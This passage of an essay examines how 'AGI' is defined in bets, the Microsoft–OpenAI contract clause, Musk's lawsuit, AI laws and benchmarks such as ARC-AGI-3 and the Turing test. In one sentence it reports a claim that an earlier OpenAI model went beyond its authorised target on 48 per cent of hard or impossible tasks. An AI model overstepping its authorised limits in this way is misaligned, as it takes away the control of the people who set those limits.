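The bar of eight tasks out of ten is very high. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete six, and would still need two of the four hardest. A contributor to gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on a physics forum, doubts that most people would find even the easier tasks as easy as Marcus supposes. Passing would therefore be more informative than failing. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality, but a system that completed only six might still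 be AGI by several respectable definitions.

On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote, in a passage that another contributor copied into the thread, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Marcus is one of the two bettors, and the judges, who have not ruled, might be more generous. For example, Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is an instance of the tenth task, but it is one proof that OpenAI picked, far short of 20 out of 20. The bet has more than a year to run.

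### What people checked without a definition

Defenders of using "AGI" loosely can object that people checked a great deal about Astra without defining the term. ARC Prize ran its own tests and published both scores, along with the reason they differed. OpenAI says that when a task was difficult or impossible, its previous model went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Outsiders can try to disprove a claim that specific. On this view, the information is in the scores, and sensible people can ignore "AGI" as a slogan.

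Mathematics provides the best example. According to Huxiu, an OpenAI vice-president announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. The mathematician who maintains the list of problems replied that this was a serious misreading, because the model had only found solutions in existing papers. OpenAI then deleted the post. When the company announced ten solutions in August 2026, it released 249 pages of manuscripts and proofs that a computer could check. People could catch the mistake in the first claim and ask for better evidence for the second without a definition of AGI.

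All of this is true, and it is a strong argument for making specific claims, but the checks tested only those claims and not the general one. Because "unsolved" had an agreed meaning, a published solution was enough for the mathematician to refute the October 2025 announcement. No discovery about Astra could refute "AGI has arrived" in the same way. A list of its failures would not be enough, because Brockman expects AGI to be jagged, nor would a low score, because nobody named the test.

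The general claim was also the one many people heard. Huang's three words are in the title of Revell's (2026) Fox Business report, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era made headlines as well. The effect of this coverage is harder to judge. Share prices moved in both directions after Huang's post, and Astra's buyers could try the model for themselves. An unchecked claim of AGI matters more when money or a legal duty depends on the term, because the claim can then change what people owe one another.

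## When a contract or a law depends on the definition

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The provision, which became known as the AGI clause, is the clearest case so far in which large sums of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". The companies announced some of its terms and a trial made others public, but several of the most quoted details come only from reports about private documents.

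### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2025

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and agreed to supply computing power. OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, according to the announcement cited in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system, according to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024).

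This suited a company that had begun as a non-profit and did not want an investor to control AGI. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined the arrangement ending with OpenAI paying its investors the capped return they had agreed to and saying "bye", with no legal recourse for the investors.

The 2019 contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition in the 36-page contract, which is almost identical to the charter's. So a commercial agreement also used the phrase "most economically valuable work", which leaves open what to count and how.

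That was less reckless than it sounds, because the board had the job of applying the vague definition, and everyone would know whether the board had made a declaration. The vagueness was mainly a problem for Microsoft, since the other party could interpret the words.

A later agreement, made in 2023, reportedly gave Microsoft some protection. In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to those documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI under the agreement only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test makes sense as a guarantee, though it sounds absurd as a theory of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what early investors could earn, so the test would have kept the arrangement going until its systems could generate enough profit to pay them in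 full.

Accounts of the profit test differ on whether the profits must already have been earned. The summary that Willison quotes refers to systems with "the ability to generate" the profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a requirement that systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns. An auditor can check profits that a company has already earned, but two honest accountants' forecasts of what a system could earn might differ by tens of billions of dollars. If the first account is right, the test was much less exact than its round number makes it seem.

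It is also unclear how the test fitted with the board's authority. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* and Fortune (2025) both describe the decision to declare AGI as OpenAI's alone until October 2025. Fortune adds that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. OODA Loop's summary of a newspaper report gives one reason for this worry, citing people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI executives, including Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. The same people said Microsoft's Satya Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft was pressing to remove the clause.

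### A panel, then a calendar

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft kept the AGI clause but changed who decided whether AGI had been reached and how much depended on that decision. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do this before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as far above the computing power used to train the leading models of the day.

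The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that neither company published the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investment and partners, the two companies issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal still stood. They wrote that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders learned that a contractual definition existed, but could not tell whether it was the charter's, the profit test or something else.

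Two months later the companies removed the trigger. The 27 April announcement (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't mention AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and others read as the end of the clause.

| Term | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
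| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continued | Ended |

Each term in the middle column that mentions the panel gave OpenAI a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a reason to want a late one. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from before the April deal, put OpenAI's payments at about 20 per cent of its revenue. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, the payments would be $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. A six-month disagreement about when a system became AGI would then be worth about $5 billion, even between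 two experts who agreed about everything the system could do.

### Whether the definition failed

There is some evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft found they could not define AGI. The charter's wording is vague, Microsoft reportedly wanted the AGI clause removed, and according to The Decoder, Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition or timeline.

However, nobody ever applied the definition, because OpenAI made no declaration under the contract for the panel to rule on. The companies had also avoided the vagueness in October 2025 by having the panel verify any declaration. An accountant then only had to check whether the panel had verified AGI, which has a plain answer, rather than judge whether a system was AGI.

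Buyers of drug companies use the same device. Reuters notes that in biotech mergers, part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. The FDA has to make difficult judgements about safety and benefit, but the buyer and the seller only need to know what it decided. A drug company can also study decades of the FDA's decisions to estimate its chances of approval. The AGI panel's weakness was that it had no past rulings to study and no publicly named members.

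The best evidence suggests that OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated for ordinary business reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* relays a report that the negotiations were prompted by OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Under the new deal, OpenAI can use any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer pays a share of its own revenue from selling OpenAI's models. The AGI trigger was one item in this larger trade. In its announcement, OpenAI refers to "certainty" and "greater predictability", which a company preparing to sell shares to the public would want.

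Even a perfect definition would not have provided that certainty. If a contract pays out when more than 50 millimetres of rain falls on one day at a named weather station, both parties will agree on whether that has happened, but neither can know in advance when it will. A strict definition of AGI would likewise have removed the risk of a dispute, but the companies still would not have known when AGI would come. A fixed date removes both problems. The end of the clause therefore shows that the two companies came to prefer a fixed date, but it is weak evidence about whether they could have agreed on what AGI meant.

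OpenAI's contracts may still include terms that depend on AGI. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's contribution to a $110 billion funding round could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Altman told CNBC after that deal that, because AGI was a "near-term thing", OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when it arrives. Both could be true, because a deal can make a payment conditional on AGI without ending anyone's rights when AGI is achieved. If the report is right, Amazon and OpenAI would need to know what counts as AGI.

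### When it pays to fix the meaning in advance

Lawyers describe this choice as one between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow illustrates the difference with speed limits. A law can forbid driving above 55 miles per hour or driving at an excessive speed. The first is a rule because lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone drives, and the second is a standard because a court decides afterward what counted as excessive.

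For Kaplow, rules and standards differ in when the work of defining them is done, and therefore in who does it. A rule takes more work to write, since lawmakers have to investigate road safety and choose a speed limit. A standard is easy to write but hard to use, because each court has to work out what speed was excessive and each driver has to guess what a court will think. So the more often people will use a law, the stronger the case for a rule, because lawmakers write it once and it saves work in every case and on every journey.

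At first sight this favours a standard for AGI, because a contractual trigger may fire only once, or never. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exact test for AGI, with human comparison groups and unseen tasks, costs $30 million to write and $2 million to run. A standard such as "when the panel finds that OpenAI has built AGI" costs $1 million in lawyers' fees to write, and $12 million for the panel's inquiry each time the question comes up. If it comes up once, the test costs $32 million in total and the standard costs $13 million.

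| Times the question comes up | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 million | $1 million |
| 1 | $32 million | $13 million |
| 2 | $34 million | $25 million |
| 3 | $36 million | $37 million |

The rule becomes cheaper only at the third use. If the triggering event never happens, the parties will have wasted $30 million on an unused test.

This leaves out the cost of planning around a law long before any court applies it, which Kaplow takes seriously. A clause that is triggered only once can affect hundreds of earlier decisions. Each time OpenAI negotiated with a cloud provider or an investor, both sides had to guess when its obligations to Microsoft might end. If each decision cost half a million dollars more under the standard, 38 of them would cancel out the standard's $19 million advantage in the second row.

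The sums at stake further weaken the case for a cheap standard. Payments are $27 million a day, and writing the rule costs in total only a little more than one day's payments, so the two companies can afford to write almost any test they like.

A bigger obstacle than money was that nobody in 2019 knew what AGI would look like, and a rule written that year would have used that year's tests. One of the hardest was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding problems that researchers released in May 2019 because models had done too well on its predecessor. By January 2021 Microsoft's own model DeBERTa had beaten the human score, and hardly anyone thought it was AGI. If the contract had set its trigger at human performance on SuperGLUE, the trigger would have been exact and checkable, but it would quite possibly have fired years too soon. A standard lets whoever applies it use what people have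 learned since it was written.

That advantage depends on who applies the standard. Kaplow's standards get their meaning from courts, which have no stake in the outcome. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" when the time comes. A company that later decides what its own goal meant has the flexibility of a standard but no independent judge.

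### "I know it when I see it"

Reuters compares the AGI clause to a famous remark about obscenity, which American courts have long struggled to define. In the early 1960s, Ohio convicted Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, for showing *Les Amants*, a French film with one explicit love scene. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), but no more than two of the six justices in the majority agreed on the reasons.

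Justice Potter Stewart thought the Constitution allowed states to punish only hard-core pornography. He said he would not try to define the term further and might never succeed if he did. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, adding that the film in the case was not hard-core pornography.

Justice Potter Stewart's test for obscenity, "I know it when I see it", was enough for him to judge a film he had already seen. It didn't help a cinema manager deciding whether to show a film later that week, who would have had to predict Stewart's verdict. Similarly, the belief that AGI will be obvious when it arrives may be enough for someone forming an opinion, but someone signing a contract needs to know in advance what will count as AGI.

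In *Miller v. California* (1973), five justices finally agreed on a test for obscenity. A work is obscene only if it meets all three parts.

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy and lustful) interest in sex.
2. The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
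3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

This test is more structured than Stewart's remark, but it is not exact. Nobody can measure how serious a work's artistic value is, and community standards may differ between two towns in the same state. The most exact element is the second part's requirement that each state write down the kinds of conduct it means. The cinema manager can consult that list, but he still has to guess what a jury would find patently offensive.

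He could easily guess wrong. A jury in Georgia convicted another cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film with well-known actors and an Oscar nomination. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Jenkins v. Georgia*, a year after *Miller*, because the film was not patently offensive. Stewart had joined a dissent in *Miller*.

American courts still use the test after more than fifty years, so a legal definition can be useful without being exact. But the courts have advantages that a panel on AGI would lack. They have applied the test to many works, defendants can learn more about the boundary from each earlier ruling, and a higher court can correct mistakes. A panel that rules on AGI only once would not build up a body of decisions, and that one case may be borderline.

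### A promise to a rival

OpenAI has also made a promise that depends on AGI, and no panel would judge whether it applied. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave as an example of a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

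The example is less exact than its two numbers make it look. It doesn't specify who estimates the chance or how, and "success" means building AGI, so any uncertainty about what counts as AGI also applies to the trigger. Even if everyone agreed that a rival had a 60 per cent chance, OpenAI could decide that the rival was not value-aligned, or that OpenAI was ahead.

Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI had an incentive to declare that it had reached AGI, because doing so would have freed it from obligations. Its 2018 promise gives it the opposite incentive, because admitting that somebody else was close would create an obligation. An exact definition would have forced OpenAI to use the same threshold in both cases, whereas a loose one lets a company be generous about its own systems and strict about a competitor's. There is no sign that OpenAI planned this, and in 2018 it took on a burden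 it could have avoided by saying nothing. Still, a rival that wanted to hold OpenAI to the promise would have little basis for doing so.

### Musk asks a court to decide

On 29 February 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court for breach of contract, among other things. He had helped to found the company and had given it $38 million in its early years. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked the court to rule that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He argued that OpenAI's board, whose membership had just changed, was not equipped to make that judgement.

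Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning for graduate students, and had earned 77 per cent on an exam for wine waiters. In a memo to staff that soon reached the press, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that GPT-4 was not AGI, since people still did vastly more of the economy's work than it did. Musk defined AGI by capability and Kwon by impact, so each could be right by his own definition.

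A court that used the charter's wording would probably have found it easy to rule that GPT-4 was not AGI. GPT-4 could pass exams, but it could not do most paid jobs on its own, however one counts them. A vague definition still has clear cases, and this was one. Musk's chances depended on ambiguity, because his complaint also described AGI as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human, which is a much easier standard to meet.

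No judge chose between the two. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, shortly before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court that August. OpenAI's lawyers also used the term loosely. In a filing in the federal case, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". Read literally, this would cover a chess program, because it omits the charter's reference to most economically valuable work.

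When the federal case came to trial in spring 2026, the main claims were that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. The Information called AGI the elephant in the courtroom because the trial hardly discussed it, even though OpenAI's mission mentions it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

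*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that on 18 May the jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the advisory verdict, which did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises or built AGI. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that an antitrust question remained open. An appeal about deadlines is unlikely to produce a legal definition of AGI.

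### What lawmakers use instead

Legislators who wanted to regulate powerful AI have mostly avoided having to define AGI by choosing other triggers for their rules. Congress did use the term in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, but as a subject for study. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes analysing technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee can do this without a precise definition, and the section does not make any company's duties begin when its system becomes AGI.

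California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses numerical thresholds to determine which companies have duties under it. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly adaptable model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Companies that train one must publish certain information about it and report serious safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

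The Act defines those risks by impact. They include a single incident in which a frontier model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. So computing power determines whom the Act covers, revenue determines who must do the most, and harm determines what they should prevent, and none of these tests depends on whether a model is as intelligent as a person.

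When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on the computing used to train frontier models. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's, with the same revenue threshold of $500 million. The change altered which companies had to comply, but it was unrelated to what any model could do. A revenue figure is at least easy to check against a company's accounts.

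The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which sounds like AGI but is much less demanding. Article 3 requires such a model to display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't require a comparison with humans, so a mediocre chatbot can qualify. "Significant generality" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines moved it towards a rule. As a rough indication, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

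Models that pose a "systemic risk" have additional duties, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The gap matters in practice. Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a typical language model by multiplying six by the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the calculation is this:

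6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The model is over the European line and reaches only about an eighth of the Californian one.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, which is a large advantage over waiting for the model's effects. The AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. But reaching the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the company can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its test results and how many businesses use it, and can change the threshold as the technology changes.

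## How strict definitions go wrong

The compute thresholds in the European and Californian laws are exact, but they are based on how much computation goes into training a model, which is only loosely connected with what the model can do. Making a term exact often has this kind of drawback. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a way to judge whether the exactness is worth it.

### Carnap's four requirements

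In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a loose concept with a precise one. He thought nobody could prove a replacement right or wrong, because the old concept is too loose to settle the matter. But some replacements are more satisfactory than others, and he gave four requirements for a good one.

1. Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
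2. Exactness: the new concept has precise rules for its use.
3. Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to state general laws or theorems.
4. Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which people once applied to whales because whales live in the sea. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept departed from the old one, but the animals it covers have far more in common, so zoologists can say more about them as a group. A definition of AGI can likewise depart from what people usually mean and still be a good one. But it needs some advantage that makes up for this, and exactness alone may not be enough. For example, "any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations" would be a terrible definition of AGI, even though it is exact and simple.

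### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues made one of the most detailed attempts to define AGI precisely. They start from a loose idea, an AI as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and make it measurable with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory draws on more than a century of psychological testing. Researchers give many people a variety of tests, then use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

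Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the theory and gave each of them ten points. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
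| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only these two models, although developers had released many better ones. In October 2025 they had said a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, and without newer scores it is hard to tell how close any model came.

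The total is less exact than it looks, because there is no fixed set of questions. The paper describes tasks, gives examples and leaves people to grade systems by hand, using the best tests available at the time. It acknowledges that graders may reach different totals. If two careful graders gave a system 98 and 100, they would disagree about whether it was AGI.

The definition also departs from ordinary use in places. A blind mathematician would fail most of the visual tests, but nobody would say she lacked general intelligence. And the definition is more demanding than "a well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100 requires mastery of every area tested, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit is more than having a college degree.

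It does much better on fruitfulness. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who co-wrote the original paper, and Hiscott use its ten scores to sort the remaining problems by difficulty. They expect ordinary engineering to fix most weaknesses in vision, hearing and speed. They think storing long-term memories will need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Researchers who disagree can see exactly which ability they disagree about.

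### What a score of 90 can hide

Suppose one system scores 100 per cent in nine domains and zero in the tenth, while another scores 90 per cent in all ten. Both have an overall score of 90 per cent. If the tenth domain is long-term memory storage, the first system retains nothing between sessions, and its owner has to explain the job again at the start of each one.

Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example. They warn that the total could mislead people and advise publishing the whole profile with it.

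Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the fault is in how the scores are combined. A plain average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but a machine with a broken part may not work at all, however good its other parts are. The geometric and harmonic means penalise low scores more heavily. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of 1/score. The table adds a third imaginary system, which scores 100 per cent in nine domains and 30 per cent in the tenth.

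| Rule for combining the scores | Nine at 100, one at 0 | All ten at 90 | Nine at 100, one at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 90 | 89 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 90 | 81 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 90 | 30 |

By the plain average, the system with the 30 beats the one that scores 90 throughout. By every other rule, it loses.

Fourati treats these rules as members of one family:

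M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. The formula gives the plain average when p is 1, the harmonic mean when p is −1, and the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent, although GPT-5's plain average is 58 per cent in the version of the data he used.

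Fourati's measure responds to imbalance, but it also requires choices. GPT-5's geometric mean should be exactly zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. Fourati reports 16 per cent because he replaces any zero with one in a million to keep the calculation from breaking down. Using one in a thousand instead would give about 31 per cent. His overall figure of 24 per cent also depends on the replacement value, and on the decision to stop at −1. He points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult puzzle test, which ranged from about 10 to 18 per cent, but the match is weak evidence because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common unit.

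The choice of rule doesn't change which systems count as AGI, because ten scores can average 100 only if each of them is 100. It does affect whether statements such as "GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI" are true, and which systems reach any pass mark below 100. Khoja and Hiscott use a pass mark of 95 in a forecast, in which Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A system that was perfect in nine domains could exceed 95 with a memory score of only 51 per cent.

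Still, other people can grade this forecast if they agree on who does the scoring. Khoja and Hiscott contrast it with the view of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AGI is about a decade away. They admit that Karpathy may not be using their definition, in which case both forecasts could come true.

### A test that a chatbot passed

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is the person. Turing's proposal was an explication much as Carnap described it the same year, and for decades the game was the most famous test of machine intelligence.

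Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with modern systems in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website for paid research participants. Interrogators talked to a human and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen told some of the systems to act like a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

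| System | Picked as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38 per cent |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36 per cent |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 21 per cent |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four when it used the persona, but usually chose the person when it didn't. Whether that second result is a failure depends on the pass mark, which Turing never clearly set. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators can't pick out the human more often than chance. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. If that is the pass mark, GPT-4.5 also passes without the persona, since interrogators were right 64 per cent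 of the time.

The result did not persuade the field that AGI had arrived, and Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of how humanlike a system is rather than a direct test of intelligence.

A definition can satisfy Carnap's requirement of similarity to the concept it replaces when it is written, but fail it seventy years later, as the Turing test did. In 1950, everyone who could hold a conversation could also do much else, such as learn a new job, so conversation was good evidence of general ability. With language models, the ability to converse no longer implied those other abilities, even though the test's rules hadn't changed. One could accuse sceptics of discarding the test because a machine had passed it, but its weaker link to general ability was also a reason to discard it.

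### A question that stayed open

The same thing can happen within a few years. In 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus asked when somebody would announce the first "weakly general" AI. To count, a single system has to meet four conditions.

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation.
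- It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande. These are puzzles about what a word like "it" refers to in a sentence.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
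- It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so four separate programs packaged together would not qualify.

In the months after GPT-4's release in 2023, the median forecast was roughly 2026. In late July 2026 the question was still open, and the median among about 1,800 forecasters was 23 August 2028. Models had improved enormously in those three years, but anyone who took the median as a measure of progress would think that AI had fallen behind schedule.

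Part of the explanation is probably that time passed. Suppose that in January 2024 a forecaster thought the event equally likely at any time from then until the end of 2028, so her median was the middle of 2026. If the event hasn't happened by that date, she has to rule out the first half of the period. Her median then moves 15 months later, to the start of October 2027, even though she has learned nothing else.

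The conditions have also become more awkward to test than difficult to meet. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, well above the roughly 600 required, and narrowly missed the WinoGrande condition with 87.5 per cent. But a model trained on much of the internet may well have seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders cannot check because developers rarely publish their training data. A company also gains little by teaching its best model a game from 1984. The median therefore partly reflects when somebody will bother to run and document the old tests.

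The question meets Carnap's requirements of exactness and simplicity fairly well, but it has lost much of its similarity to what people mean by general AI. It is also less fruitful, because a change in the median could reflect new views about AI or about the question's wording.

### One model, two scores

Even a current test can give an exact score whose meaning depends on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the environments isolate abstract reasoning and combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real-world tasks also demand.

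GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, the "provider adapter". According to Business Standard, the standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions, while the adapter lets Astra keep its reasoning. The model was identical in both runs, so the 37-point gap comes from how much of its earlier reasoning it could use.

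A rule that "AGI begins at 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" would have to specify the harness, because Astra would qualify with one harness and not with another. It would also have to specify a date, because Constantin (2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The title of Constantin's paper, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, since Astra solved most of the test without the adapter.

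Which score is appropriate depends on the comparison. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the higher figure, 99.9 per cent, because rival developers cannot use the adapter. That is a good reason not to use that figure to rank Astra above other companies' models. But testing with the adapter may be fairer when comparing Astra with people. Human testers remember what they just tried, and they would do much worse if someone erased their plans after every move.

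An exact definition of AGI has to specify which aids count as part of the system. If a model cannot store memories and is instead fed an enormous record of past work, Hendrycks and colleagues would question whether that memory belongs to the system. They call workarounds that disguise a missing ability "capability contortions", and they think this one becomes impractical for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But people also rely on notebooks and files, and nobody concludes from this that they lack intelligence.

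ARC Prize says that even a nearly perfect score does not prove AGI. According to Live Science, its reason is that the test environments are closed and deterministic, meaning that the rules are fixed and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. By contrast, a manager who gives two employees the same instruction may get different results. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, still called Astra the best model the foundation had tested and a "meaningful step change". Both statements can be true because a test can measure an important part of general intelligence without measuring all of it.

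In a discussion titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had applied similar reasoning to the previous version of the test. On this view, the test can rule out AGI but can't confirm it. Many tests work this way. A driving examiner can fail a candidate who can't read a number plate at 20 metres, but reading it doesn't show that the candidate can drive.

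The value of a one-way test still depends on its conditions. If a model fails because the harness erased its reasoning, the failure is weak evidence against general intelligence. Success at least removes an objection, since after September 2026 a sceptic could no longer cite an inability to solve unfamiliar puzzles of this kind as a reason to deny that Astra was AGI.

### When a test becomes a target

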